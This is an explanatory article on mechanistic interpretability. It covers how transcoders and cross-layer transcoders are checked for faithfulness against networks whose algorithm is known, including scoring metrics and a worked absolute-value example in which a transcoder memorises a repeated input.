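# Testing transcoders on networks whose algorithm is already known

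## What transcoders replace, and why a known algorithm is needed to check them

A transcoder is a neural network trained to imitate one part of a larger network, usually an MLP layer, in a form that people can read. MLP layers are one of the two kinds of layer that make up a language model. Transcoders belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the steps it computes internally. Since 2024 they have become one of the main tools for tracing how a language model gets from a prompt to an answer.

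A transcoder can reproduce a layer's outputs almost perfectly but compute them differently. Researchers can't check for this directly in a large language model because they don't know the true steps. Several have therefore tested transcoders on networks whose steps they know because they built the networks by hand, compiled them from programs or had already reverse-engineered them.

### Neurons and superposition

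A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Every layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything that earlier layers wrote. Attention layers move information from one token to another. MLP layers (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron) work on each token separately. In its simplest form an MLP layer computes

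$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j v_j \,\text{ReLU}(u_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

where $x$ is the vector that the layer reads and each $j$ is one neuron. The neuron's input weights $u_j$ and its offset $b_j$ determine how active it is. Its output weights $v_j$ are the direction it adds to the residual stream. ReLU is the function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

Reading such a layer would be easy if each neuron stood for one thing. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give the example of an ideal image classifier in which one neuron fires only for the colour red and another only for a left-facing curve. Real neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores or computes more features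 than it has neurons or dimensions, so the features overlap. Elhage and colleagues studied this in small networks with artificial data, where superposition became useful once the features were sparse, meaning that each one is absent from most inputs. Two sparse features seldom occur together, so they can share neurons with little interference. When they do occur together, they interfere with each other, and the network needs its nonlinear functions to filter this out.

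Researchers again disagree about how much superposition real models contain. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that researchers had misread the classic examples. He estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job if their positive and negative activations are counted separately, though he calls this a working hypothesis. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. By contrast, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still assume that each neuron serves several features. If superposition is rare, the case for replacing neurons is weaker. But Shone and Dunlap note that few interpretability tools currently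 work with neurons, while many work with learned features.

### The transcoder

The older tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder. It takes a vector from inside the model and rebuilds that same vector as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a very large stock. A transcoder has the same build and a different target: it takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output. Others had suggested the idea before, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, were the ones who worked it out, on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Their transcoder is

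$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{dec}\,z(x) + b_{dec}$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. The matching row of $W_{enc}$ is the feature's encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is its decoder vector, which is what the feature writes. In shape this is just another MLP layer. It is much wider than the original, though, and training pushes nearly all of its features to zero on any one input. The loss that training minimises has two terms:

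$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z(x)\|_1$$

The squared difference is the reconstruction error. The other term sums the feature activations, so a larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse fit. Neither term includes the original layer's neurons or weights. The transcoder learns only from input-output pairs, so any set of features that fits those pairs sparsely gets a good score.

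Transcoders were attractive because they simplify the tracing of circuits, the chains of features that produce a behaviour. Suppose a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP layer seems to switch on some feature after it. With sparse autoencoders, a researcher can confirm this on one prompt, but because the layer's nonlinear neurons lie between the two features, the connection may vanish on another prompt, or English surnames may also switch on the later feature. With transcoders, the nonlinear step is inside the feature. The direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one is then the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector, and that dot product is the same for every prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues could identify one feature in the small model GPT-2 from its weights alone, because the tokens that activated it most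 were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski".

In a blind comparison of readability, 41 of 50 transcoder features showed a clear pattern, against 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder. That is a good result for readability, but it isn't evidence about whether the original layer computes with those features.

Later versions mostly differ in how they keep the features sparse. ReLU on its own needs a penalty, as in the loss above. JumpReLU sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, which is learned for each feature during training. TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Researchers report sparsity as L0, the average number of features active on an input, and usually give reconstruction error as a share of the output's variance. Both are still high in current work. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained several designs on the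 36-layer model Qwen3-8B-Base. The best one used 360 active features per token, counted over all layers, and left 27% of the variance unexplained. A JumpReLU version left 32% unexplained with 452 features.

### Letting features write to later layers

The simplest way to cover a whole model is to train one transcoder for each MLP layer. The features of these per-layer transcoders, or PLTs, write only to the output of their own layer. PLT circuits tend to be long because similar features appear in layer after layer. In one example from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the prompt pairs Zagreb with Croatia, and the model must then supply the partner of Copenhagen. The PLT graph contained a seven-step path in which every feature stood for Copenhagen.

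Their answer, now the standard recipe, was the cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and may write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later layer, with a separate decoder vector for each. If $x^l$ is what the model's residual stream contains at layer $l$, the features there have activations

$$a^l = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^l\, x^l)$$

and the prediction for the layer's MLP output is a sum over that layer and all earlier ones:

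$$\hat{y}^l = \sum_{l' \le l} W_{dec}^{l' \to l}\, a^{l'}$$

For layer 3, say, the prediction is $W_{dec}^{1\to3}a^1 + W_{dec}^{2\to3}a^2 + W_{dec}^{3\to3}a^3$. A PLT would have only the last of these terms. All the layers train together on one loss,

$$\sum_l \|\hat{y}^l - y^l\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_l \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^l\|\,a_i^l\big)$$

where $y^l$ is the true MLP output, $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researcher sets, and $W_{dec,i}^l$ is all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors joined end to end. The function tanh levels off at 1, so the penalty comes close to counting the active features. A feature that writes to ten layers incurs one such term, the same as a feature that writes to one.

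With this design, the seven Copenhagen steps collapsed into features at layer 1. In the graph for a similar prompt, the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. Ameisen and colleagues consider the shorter paths easier to read but also a risk, because the CLT's causal structure differs from the model's. In the PLT graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other. If the original model also does this, the CLT graph leaves it out.

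### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Once every MLP layer has a substitute, researchers can swap them all in, leave the attention layers unchanged, and run the result, called a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues did this for an 18-layer research model with a CLT of 10 million features. On prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's half the time. Small errors in early layers feed into later ones and grow.

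To study a single prompt, they therefore use a corrected version called the local replacement model. They run the original on the prompt, record where its attention layers took information from and how it scaled its vectors, and hold those quantities fixed. At every layer and token, they then add whatever the CLT's prediction missed. These corrections guarantee that the local replacement model gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the features are the right ones.

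With everything else frozen, the only nonlinear steps left are those inside the features, and the influence of one feature on another is a simple product. An attribution graph is a drawing of these influences for one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error corrections and the possible outputs. The edge from a source $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

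where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes from its decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector. The edges into a feature sum to the feature's input before its threshold. Pruning then removes the weak nodes and edges. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the finished graph has two main branches. One runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that favour the names of sports in general, and the other runs from Jordan's name to features for basketball.

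This graph describes the replacement model. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, write that the circuits belong to the replacement model and that researchers assume they also represent the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that matching outputs is a test of behaviour, and that no test of behaviour can separate two mechanisms that behave alike. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a CLT with zero error on its training data might have learned a fundamentally different function. Such a CLT would lack what they call mechanistic faithfulness, which means reaching the outputs by the same steps as the original.

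Researchers can partly check a graph by suppressing a feature's contribution inside the original model and seeing whether the later effects match the graph's predictions. Across pairs of features, predicted influence and measured effect had a rank correlation of 0.72, far better than chance. The overall patterns of effects in the local replacement and the original were fairly similar one layer after the intervention but diverged over the following layers. These experiments are coarse because they usually suppress several features at once, at whichever layers give the largest effect. When a prediction fails, they also do not show what the original was doing instead.

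### The same outputs by different steps

Olah (2025) compares the problem to sorting algorithms in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note whose results Olah calls very preliminary. One algorithm inserts each item into its place among those already sorted. Another splits the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them. Both produce the same sorted list, so someone who saw only the unsorted and sorted lists could not tell which algorithm had run.

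In Olah's view, this worry mostly doesn't apply to sparse autoencoders, because they model what a network represents. Their features describe a vector that exists in the network, and the description still holds even if a poor choice of features makes the network's next step hard to follow. A transcoder models how the network computes one vector from another, and it can be readable, sparse and accurate on ordinary inputs while being wrong about the mechanism. The error may show up only on unusual inputs, where the transcoder and the true mechanism give different answers, and those are often the inputs people most want an explanation to cover.

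Olah also cautions against exaggerating the danger, because a transcoder has to match the model's true output at every layer and has only one nonlinear step to do it. Similarly, if two sorting programs had to agree on the entire contents of memory after each operation, they would probably have to be the same program. Ameisen and colleagues likewise hope that matching each layer's output and training on varied data will keep a CLT close to the original model.

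This argument works well for PLTs, where any departure has to fit inside a single layer, but it seems weaker for CLTs. A CLT must also match every layer's output, but the formula above lets a feature at layer 1 supply part of layer 5's output directly. The contents of memory can then agree at every step even though the route from one step to the next has changed. Both kinds of failure have occurred in small examples. Olah found a PLT-style transcoder that memorised an input that the original layer did not treat specially, and Lange and colleagues found a CLT that bypassed an intermediate step in a network for a Boolean function.

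The test is possible because, in both examples, the researchers knew the correct description of the network before they started. In such a test, the researcher records the inputs and outputs of the network's MLP layers and trains a transcoder on them with the usual loss, without using the known algorithm. The transcoder has to fit well, since a bad fit would only show that training had failed. The researcher then compares its features, and the connections between them, with the steps the network is known to perform. A mismatch is an error that the loss could not detect, and a single clear case shows that low error and sparse features do not guarantee the right mechanism. A match proves less, because a transcoder that recovers the steps of a network with five neurons may still miss those of a model with billions of parameters.

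## What counts as the true mechanism, and how a match is scored

To judge whether a transcoder's mechanism is right, a researcher has to define what it means for two networks to work in the same way, and then measure whether they do. Researchers use "faithful" in at least four senses, and a transcoder can be faithful in the weaker senses but not the stronger ones.

### Four standards, from same outputs to same steps

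The weakest standard requires the replacement to give the same outputs as the original on the training inputs, which reconstruction error measures. A stricter standard requires the same outputs on other inputs too, including unusual ones. A researcher can also intervene by changing the same quantity inside the original and the replacement and checking that the effects agree. The strictest standard requires the replacement to compute the same intermediate quantities as the original, each from the same earlier quantities.

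A small example shows how much these standards can differ. Suppose that layer 1 of a network reads a number $x$ and writes $m = \text{ReLU}(x)$, and that layer 2 reads $m$ and writes $y = \text{ReLU}(m-1)$. A CLT can imitate the network with two features at layer 1, one that writes $\text{ReLU}(x)$ to layer 1's output and one that writes $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ straight to layer 2's output. This CLT matches the original at both layers for every $x$, so no input can distinguish them, but an intervention can. If $x = 3$ and the researcher sets $m$ to zero before layer 2 reads it, the original's $y$ falls from 2 to 0, while the CLT's $y$ stays at 2 because it doesn't depend on $m$. Even a PLT could miss the original's dependence on $m$, since $x$ is still in the residual stream at layer 2 and a feature there could read $x$ instead.

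Researchers disagree about whether such a difference matters. When a version of *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* appeared online, one reader asked to see the CLT fail on inputs outside its training set. The reader considered unfaithful circuits a problem only if they led to wrong predictions about such inputs. One of the writers replied that two models could both multiply any pair of numbers perfectly but have different circuits, because one used repeated addition and the other used the school method.

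Judging an explanation only by its outputs is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict what the model will output. It is harder to defend for someone who wants to alter the model, or to find out whether it works out an answer or looks it up. For example, repeated addition computes 3 × 4 through the running totals 3, 6, 9 and 12. Adding 1 when the total is 6 changes the answer to 13, but an explanation based on the school method has no such total to change. The steps also matter for prediction in practice, because nobody can test every input, and shared steps are one of the few reasons to expect the explanation and the model to agree on untested ones.

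Published definitions of the strictest standard usually refer to activations. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate activations at each layer match the model's own over some distribution of inputs. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues adopt this definition in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) and stress that faithfulness depends on the chosen inputs and may be approximate. The CLT in the example meets this definition exactly on ordinary inputs, even though it leaves out a step. So the comparison also has to cover which quantity depends on which. Gauderis and colleagues allow for this by letting the researcher measure the match on data from interventions.

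It is less clear how many interventions have to agree. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict test. Its method splits a model's weights into small components and estimates which ones matter on a given input. The rest must be removable in any combination without changing the output. Removing them all together would be too lenient a test, because components can cancel out. If one adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, deleting both changes nothing, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model uses neither.

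According to a colleague, Bushnaq has a further criterion: every ablation in the replacement, meaning the removal of one of its parts, should have a counterpart in the original's weights. A counterpart in the activations would not be evidence of a match, because a researcher can always create one by running the altered replacement and pasting its output into the original. For example, suppose a matrix of four numbers multiplies every two-dimensional vector by 5, and a hundred features share those two dimensions, each with its own direction. A transcoder might give each feature a separate unit, but no change to the four numbers switches off one feature and leaves the other ninety-nine alone, so the hundred units fail the criterion. The colleague suspected that transcoders are incompatible with the criterion. That seems too strong for the simplest networks, where a transcoder could have one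 feature per neuron, and deleting a feature would correspond to deleting its neuron.

### Whether there is one true mechanism

The stricter standards assume that the original has one definite set of steps, which is open to dispute even for ordinary programs. Euclid found the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated subtraction, but modern textbooks give a version with division under his name. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) uses such cases to question whether competent computer scientists would always agree on what counts as the same algorithm. A 2025 paper with the same main title sets out two standard definitions. One treats programs as the same if they always give the same outputs, even if one uses a fast method and the other a brute-force search. The other requires identical code, so renaming a variable makes a new algorithm.

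Neural networks can also differ in trivial ways that leave their function unchanged. One is the order of the neurons in a layer. Another is scale, because multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights and offset by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number has no effect on the function. For example, $3\,\text{ReLU}(2x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(6x)$ are the same function. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that every ReLU network shape with at least two units in the input layer and in each hidden layer has a region of weight settings in which the function determines the weights, apart from reordering and rescaling. The paper also constructs regions in which the function does not determine the weights, even though no neuron is superfluous.

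Interpretability researchers rarely describe a network weight by weight, however, and coarser descriptions are far less unique. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on Boolean functions and counted the explanations that met the field's usual criteria. They worked in two directions:

- Starting from the network, they looked for circuits, here meaning subsets of neurons and connections that still give the right answers when everything else is deleted. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate.
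- Starting from an algorithm, they looked for places in the network where its variables might sit. To check a place, they replaced the activations there with those from another input and compared the result with the same swap in the algorithm. The share of swaps that agree is the interchange accuracy.

Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It contained 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent readings each. They also started from an algorithm and searched for where the network implements it. They tried only two algorithms this way and found 159 placements with perfect interchange accuracy, with some for each algorithm. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network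 on several functions at once reduced the number of readings, but no network in the width experiment had exactly one circuit reading.

Language models seem to have the same problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports interchangeable circuits with different structures in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters from the open Pythia family. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

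*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why several explanations may fit a network's behaviour. There may be too few observations to choose between them, or the network may contain several routes, each sufficient to produce the behaviour. If there are several routes, it is wrong to speak of "the" mechanism. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) describe a related case, where differently worded prompts for one task activate different circuits in the same model.

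One pragmatic response is to stop requiring a unique explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simplified model that researchers should judge by how well it answers a stated set of questions. On this view, researchers would still need to test a transcoder, but they would have to say which questions it is meant to answer.

The circuit criterion doesn't constrain the neurons outside the circuit, so many circuits can pass it. Hand-built networks are less open to this ambiguity because the person who sets every weight knows what every neuron reads and writes. The neurons can still be reordered and rescaled, but this doesn't change which quantity depends on which.

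The designer of a small network knows which algorithm its weights carry out, having chosen them for that purpose. Knowing the weights alone wouldn't be enough, since researchers also know every weight of an open language model. If each step has its own neuron, anyone can read the steps off the weights. The reply is therefore weaker for trained networks whose algorithm a researcher worked out afterwards. In those networks, the known algorithm is itself an explanation of the kind that Méloux and colleagues counted, so a mismatch may mean that this explanation is wrong rather than the transcoder.

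### Scoring the match

Causal abstraction, the formal theory of matching an algorithm to a network, gives only a yes-or-no answer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this makes partial or imperfect explanations hard to reason about. Trained transcoders are always imperfect, so researchers need graded scores.

**Mean-max cosine similarity** compares vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, take the true vectors $u_1, \dots, u_N$ of a layer's neurons and the learned vectors $r_1, \dots, r_D$, and compute

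$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(u_i, r_j)$$

The score is the average similarity between each true vector and its closest learned vector. Suppose the true vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the learned ones are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The best matches have similarities of 1 and 0.8, so the score is 0.9. Reordering or rescaling the neurons rightly leaves the score unchanged.

Suppose we add a third learned vector, (0.71, 0.71), which corresponds to nothing in the original. The score is still 0.9, because extra vectors can never lower it. If we instead match each learned vector to its closest true one, the similarities are 1, 0.8 and 0.71, and the average drops to 0.84. A large dictionary will also contain fairly close matches by chance, so the score means little without the score of random vectors for comparison. The average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed.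 A score of 0.7 could mean that every unit is roughly right, or that half are perfect and the other half have a similarity of 0.4.

Researchers can apply the formula to encoder vectors and to decoder vectors. High scores on both do not show that the vectors are paired correctly, since one feature might have a neuron's encoder and another feature its decoder. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) avoids this problem by looking for neuron features, which are transcoder features whose encoder and decoder both match the same neuron with a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7. This method compares weights and doesn't measure when a feature is active, so a feature with the right vectors would count even if its activation threshold were so high that it never switched on.

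**Jacobian alignment** depends on which features are active. The Jacobian of a layer at a given input is a table of derivatives, where the entry in row $i$ and column $k$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes when input $k$ changes slightly. For a ReLU layer, it equals the sum of $v_j u_j^\top$ over the active neurons, where $u_j$ and $v_j$ are neuron $j$'s input and output weights. Olah suggests the Jacobian as a natural standard form for a layer's weights because reordering or rescaling neurons doesn't change it.

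Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, write out the Jacobians of the MLP and its transcoder as two long vectors, take their cosine similarity and average over inputs. With $J$ for the MLP's Jacobian and $\hat{J}$ for the transcoder's, the score at one input is

$$\frac{\sum_{i,k} J_{ik}\,\hat{J}_{ik}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,k} J_{ik}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,k} \hat{J}_{ik}^2}}$$

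Take a layer with two outputs, $\text{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2)$, and a transcoder with a single feature that computes $(x_1+x_2)/2$ and writes the result to both outputs. At the input (1, 1) both give (1, 1), so the reconstruction error is zero. But the layer's first output depends only on $x_1$, while the transcoder's depends equally on $x_1$ and $x_2$. The Jacobians are

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{J} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

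and their alignment is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71.

A high score is evidence only about small changes to the sampled inputs. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that this first-order comparison differs from faithfulness under interventions, where a larger change may push a feature across its threshold. The score also doesn't depend on the overall scale of the derivatives, so a transcoder whose derivatives are all double the true values gets a perfect 1.

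Low scores can also mislead. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian (the number of independent directions it can respond to) is at most the number of active features. If a layer passes 100 inputs straight through to 100 outputs, a transcoder with 25 active features cannot score above $\sqrt{25/100} = 0.5$, however good its features are. Olah gives another reason not to expect a perfect match. If a layer spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian contains small traces of those other features, which a good transcoder might correctly leave out.

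**Ablating a handoff** tests the connection between two layers. The researcher removes what the earlier layer wrote before the later layer reads it, does the same in the replacement, and compares the changes in the output. In the network with $m$ and $y$, the output changed by 2 in the original and by 0 in the CLT. The derivative of $y$ with respect to $x$ is 1 in both networks when $x$ is above 1, so it would not have revealed this difference.

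This test requires the researcher to already know where the handoff is. If the original network has a backup route, removing the main one may have no visible effect, making a real handoff look unimportant. An ablation can also put a network into a state that no ordinary input produces. A large difference may then only mean that the transcoder fits badly in such states, so it helps to try partial ablations as well.

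**Comparison on unseen inputs** is the easiest test because it needs only outputs. Suppose the original computes $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and the training inputs are all −1 or 1. A transcoder that computes $\text{ReLU}(2x-1)$ has zero error on those inputs, but it gives 0.5 instead of 0.75 at $x = 0.75$, and 3 instead of 2 at $x = 2$. The reader who wanted to see the CLT fail proposed a similar test, with non-binary inputs to the Boolean network. If the outputs differ, the two functions are different, but the test doesn't show which step is wrong. The CLT that bypasses $m$ could also pass this test.

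### Kinds of mismatch

| Mismatch | What the transcoder does | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Added mechanism | Has a feature for something the original never does, such as recognising one repeated training input and writing out its whole answer | Jacobian alignment on the affected inputs; similarity from learned vectors to true ones |
| Skipped step | Goes straight from input to result and omits an intermediate that the original computes | Ablation of the handoff |
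| Split unit | Uses several features for one true unit, each active on some of the inputs that activate the unit | Number of features that correspond to each true unit |
| Mixed or partial match | Blends several true units in one feature, or copies only a unit's encoder or only its decoder | Middling cosine similarities; encoder and decoder checks on the same feature |

These mismatches differ in seriousness. Olah distinguishes failures of faithfulness, where the transcoder has the wrong mechanism, from failures of simplicity, where it has the right one in a needlessly complicated form. Added mechanisms and skipped steps are failures of faithfulness, while splitting may only be a failure of simplicity. If ten features together cover the range of one neuron and each writes the same output the neuron would have, the description is accurate but longer than necessary. It becomes false when the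 original network applies one general rule and the features amount to a table of separate answers. Lindsey and colleagues call this tendency shattering.

Mixed features are the hardest to judge. In a layer with superposition, a transcoder feature that combines three neurons may be an error or the unit the network uses. If the network's algorithm is known, the researcher can check which it is.

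## A hand-built one-layer network: absolute value and a memorised input

The smallest test of this kind uses a single layer that replaces each number in its input with its absolute value. Olah ran it in August 2025 and asked readers to treat the results like early experiments a colleague describes briefly at a lab meeting, with low confidence in every claim. But the layer is so simple that its correct description is hardly open to dispute, and a reader can check the transcoder's mistake by hand.

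### Two neurons for each number

For each coordinate $x_i$ of the input, the layer computes

$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

If $x_i = -0.4$, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. Every coordinate has its own pair of neurons, and no coordinate affects another's output. A faithful transcoder should therefore have one feature for the positive side of each coordinate and one for the negative side.

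Elhage and colleagues used absolute value in 2022 because ReLU neurons can compute it in an obvious way. They trained networks on the task, and one with three coordinates and six neurons found exactly this solution. Networks with only 40 neurons for 100 coordinates used superposition when the inputs were sparse enough. Olah left superposition out. The original network in Olah's test is the formula itself, with all the neurons it needs, so the test is easy to pass because the transcoder has no overlapping features to separate.

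The training inputs are sparse. Each coordinate has a fixed probability, which Olah calls the density, of being a random number between −1 and 1. Otherwise it is zero.

With a plain L1 sparsity penalty, which adds up the activations, the transcoders used their spare capacity for duplicate features and were messier in general. L1 doesn't discourage duplicates, because two copies of a unit at half strength add ½ + ½ to the penalty, the same as the unit itself. Olah therefore used the tanh form, which penalises copies more. *Circuits Updates* (2025), research notes from the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, set the constant inside the tanh to 4. A feature with activation 1 and a decoder vector of length 1 then adds tanh(4), or about 1.00, to the penalty, while two half-strength copies add 2 tanh(2), or about 1.93.

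L1 also makes activations too small. If a feature's activation $a$ should be 1, minimising $(1-a)^2 + 0.2a$ gives 0.9. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe an early attempt to fix this in sparse autoencoders with a tanh penalty, which pushes weak activations towards zero as hard as L1 does but barely affects strong ones. The fit improved at a given sparsity, but the features became much harder to interpret. Many were active very often, some on more than 10% of inputs, and the team set the idea aside for a time. The tanh penalty did not cause this problem in Olah's small network.

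With these settings, the transcoder easily found the true units. To check this, Olah wrote down a library of circuits that the transcoder might learn, including $\text{ReLU}(x_i)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x_i)$ for the coordinates. Olah then recorded what each library circuit and each learned feature would add to the output over a large sample of inputs, and looked for a few circuits whose contributions together explained each feature's contribution. The unexplained part is the residual. This comparison depends on what a feature does as well as on its weights, so a feature with the right vectors but the wrong threshold would not match well. In the run without repeated data, the features matched the true units almost exactly, with a small residual.

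### A repeated input

Olah then changed only the training data. A fixed share of the inputs became copies of a single point,

$$p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$$

The layer itself stayed the same. It has no special treatment for $p$: three positive-side neurons each pass on a 1, and the output is $p$ again. But the transcoder acquired a new feature, which adds

$$p \,\text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

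to the output. Here $p \cdot x$ is just $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, and $\lambda$ is the feature's own gain, not the weight of the sparsity penalty. The feature's encoder recognises $p$, and its decoder writes out the whole answer for $p$ in one go.

Olah calls this a datapoint feature, a term that goes back to *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023), which contrasted such features with "generalizing" ones. In those experiments, the network under study memorised its training examples because it had too few of them. Olah's original network is a fixed formula that was never trained, so only the transcoder can have memorised $p$.

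The loss favours a transcoder that memorises $p$. On $p$, the true solution has three active features and the shortcut has one. With the tanh penalty and the constant at 4, the penalties are about 3 and 1. Plain L1, weighted by the length of the decoder vector, would give 3 and $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. So the penalty that removed the duplicates also favours memorising more strongly than plain L1 would, at least by this calculation. Reconstruction error doesn't distinguish the two solutions, since both give the right output on $p$.

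There is a price, however. If the three true units stayed as they were, they would add their own (1, 1, 1) on top of the datapoint feature's, and the output would be double what it should be. In a run where $p$ made up 5% of the data, Olah found that these three features had rotated so that they no longer switched on for $p$. To see what such a rotation does, take $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$ for the datapoint feature, and let the feature for $x_1$ compute $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_3)$, with the features for $x_2$ and $x_3$ built the same way. The negative-side features stay correct. These weights are only an illustration, but they show where the errors fall:

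| First three inputs | True output | Datapoint feature alone | Whole transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0.5) | (1, 1, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.75, 0.5) |
| (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (0.8, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, 0.4, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0) |
| (0, −0.8, 0) | (0, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0.8, 0.4) |

The transcoder is exact on $p$ but wrong on nearby inputs. For (1, 1, 0.5), the datapoint feature's input is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, so it writes 0.5 to all three outputs, although the first two should still be 1. The rotated features only partly make up the difference, and they also cause errors further away, such as the false 0.4s in the last row. Training would find a better compromise than these weights, but its benefit on $p$ would still have to outweigh the errors it causes elsewhere.

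### When the shortcut pays

Olah needed an automatic way to tell how much a transcoder had memorised. For each feature, take what it writes on $p$, measure how far this points towards $p$, and subtract the most it writes to any one of the first three coordinates:

$$m = \text{ReLU}\big(y_f(p) \cdot \hat{p} \;-\; \max_{j \le 3}\, y_f(p) \cdot e_j\big)$$

Here $y_f(p)$ is the feature's contribution, $\hat{p}$ is $p$ scaled to length 1, and $e_j$ is the direction of coordinate $j$. The datapoint feature writes (1, 1, 1), which scores 1.73 − 1 = 0.73. A true unit writes (1, 0, 0), so the bracket is 0.58 − 1, which is negative, and the score is zero. A feature that blended two coordinates and wrote (1, 1, 0) would score 0.15. The transcoder's memorisation score is the sum over all features. Olah calls the measure crude, and it only works because the repeated point is already known.

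A datapoint feature of this kind forms only if the training set contains a repeated point and the penalty rewards sparse activations. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, the memorisation score depended on their product, so more repetition could make up for a weaker penalty, and vice versa.

The arithmetic above suggests why. Each copy of $p$ saves the transcoder about two active features. Averaged over the training data, the saving is

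$$2 \times \text{share of repeats} \times \text{weight of the penalty}$$

As long as repeats are fairly rare, the errors on ordinary inputs do about the same harm whichever factor is larger. The shortcut should therefore become worthwhile once the product of the two factors passes some level. This is a simplification, because the density also affects how often the errors occur.

These errors add little to the training loss because the data is sparse. If each coordinate is active in 10% of ordinary inputs, the first three are all positive in only about one ordinary input in 8,000. If $p$ makes up 5% of the data, the training set has about 420 copies of $p$ for every ordinary input in which those three coordinates are all positive. The transcoder is therefore trained on very few inputs near $p$ other than $p$ itself.

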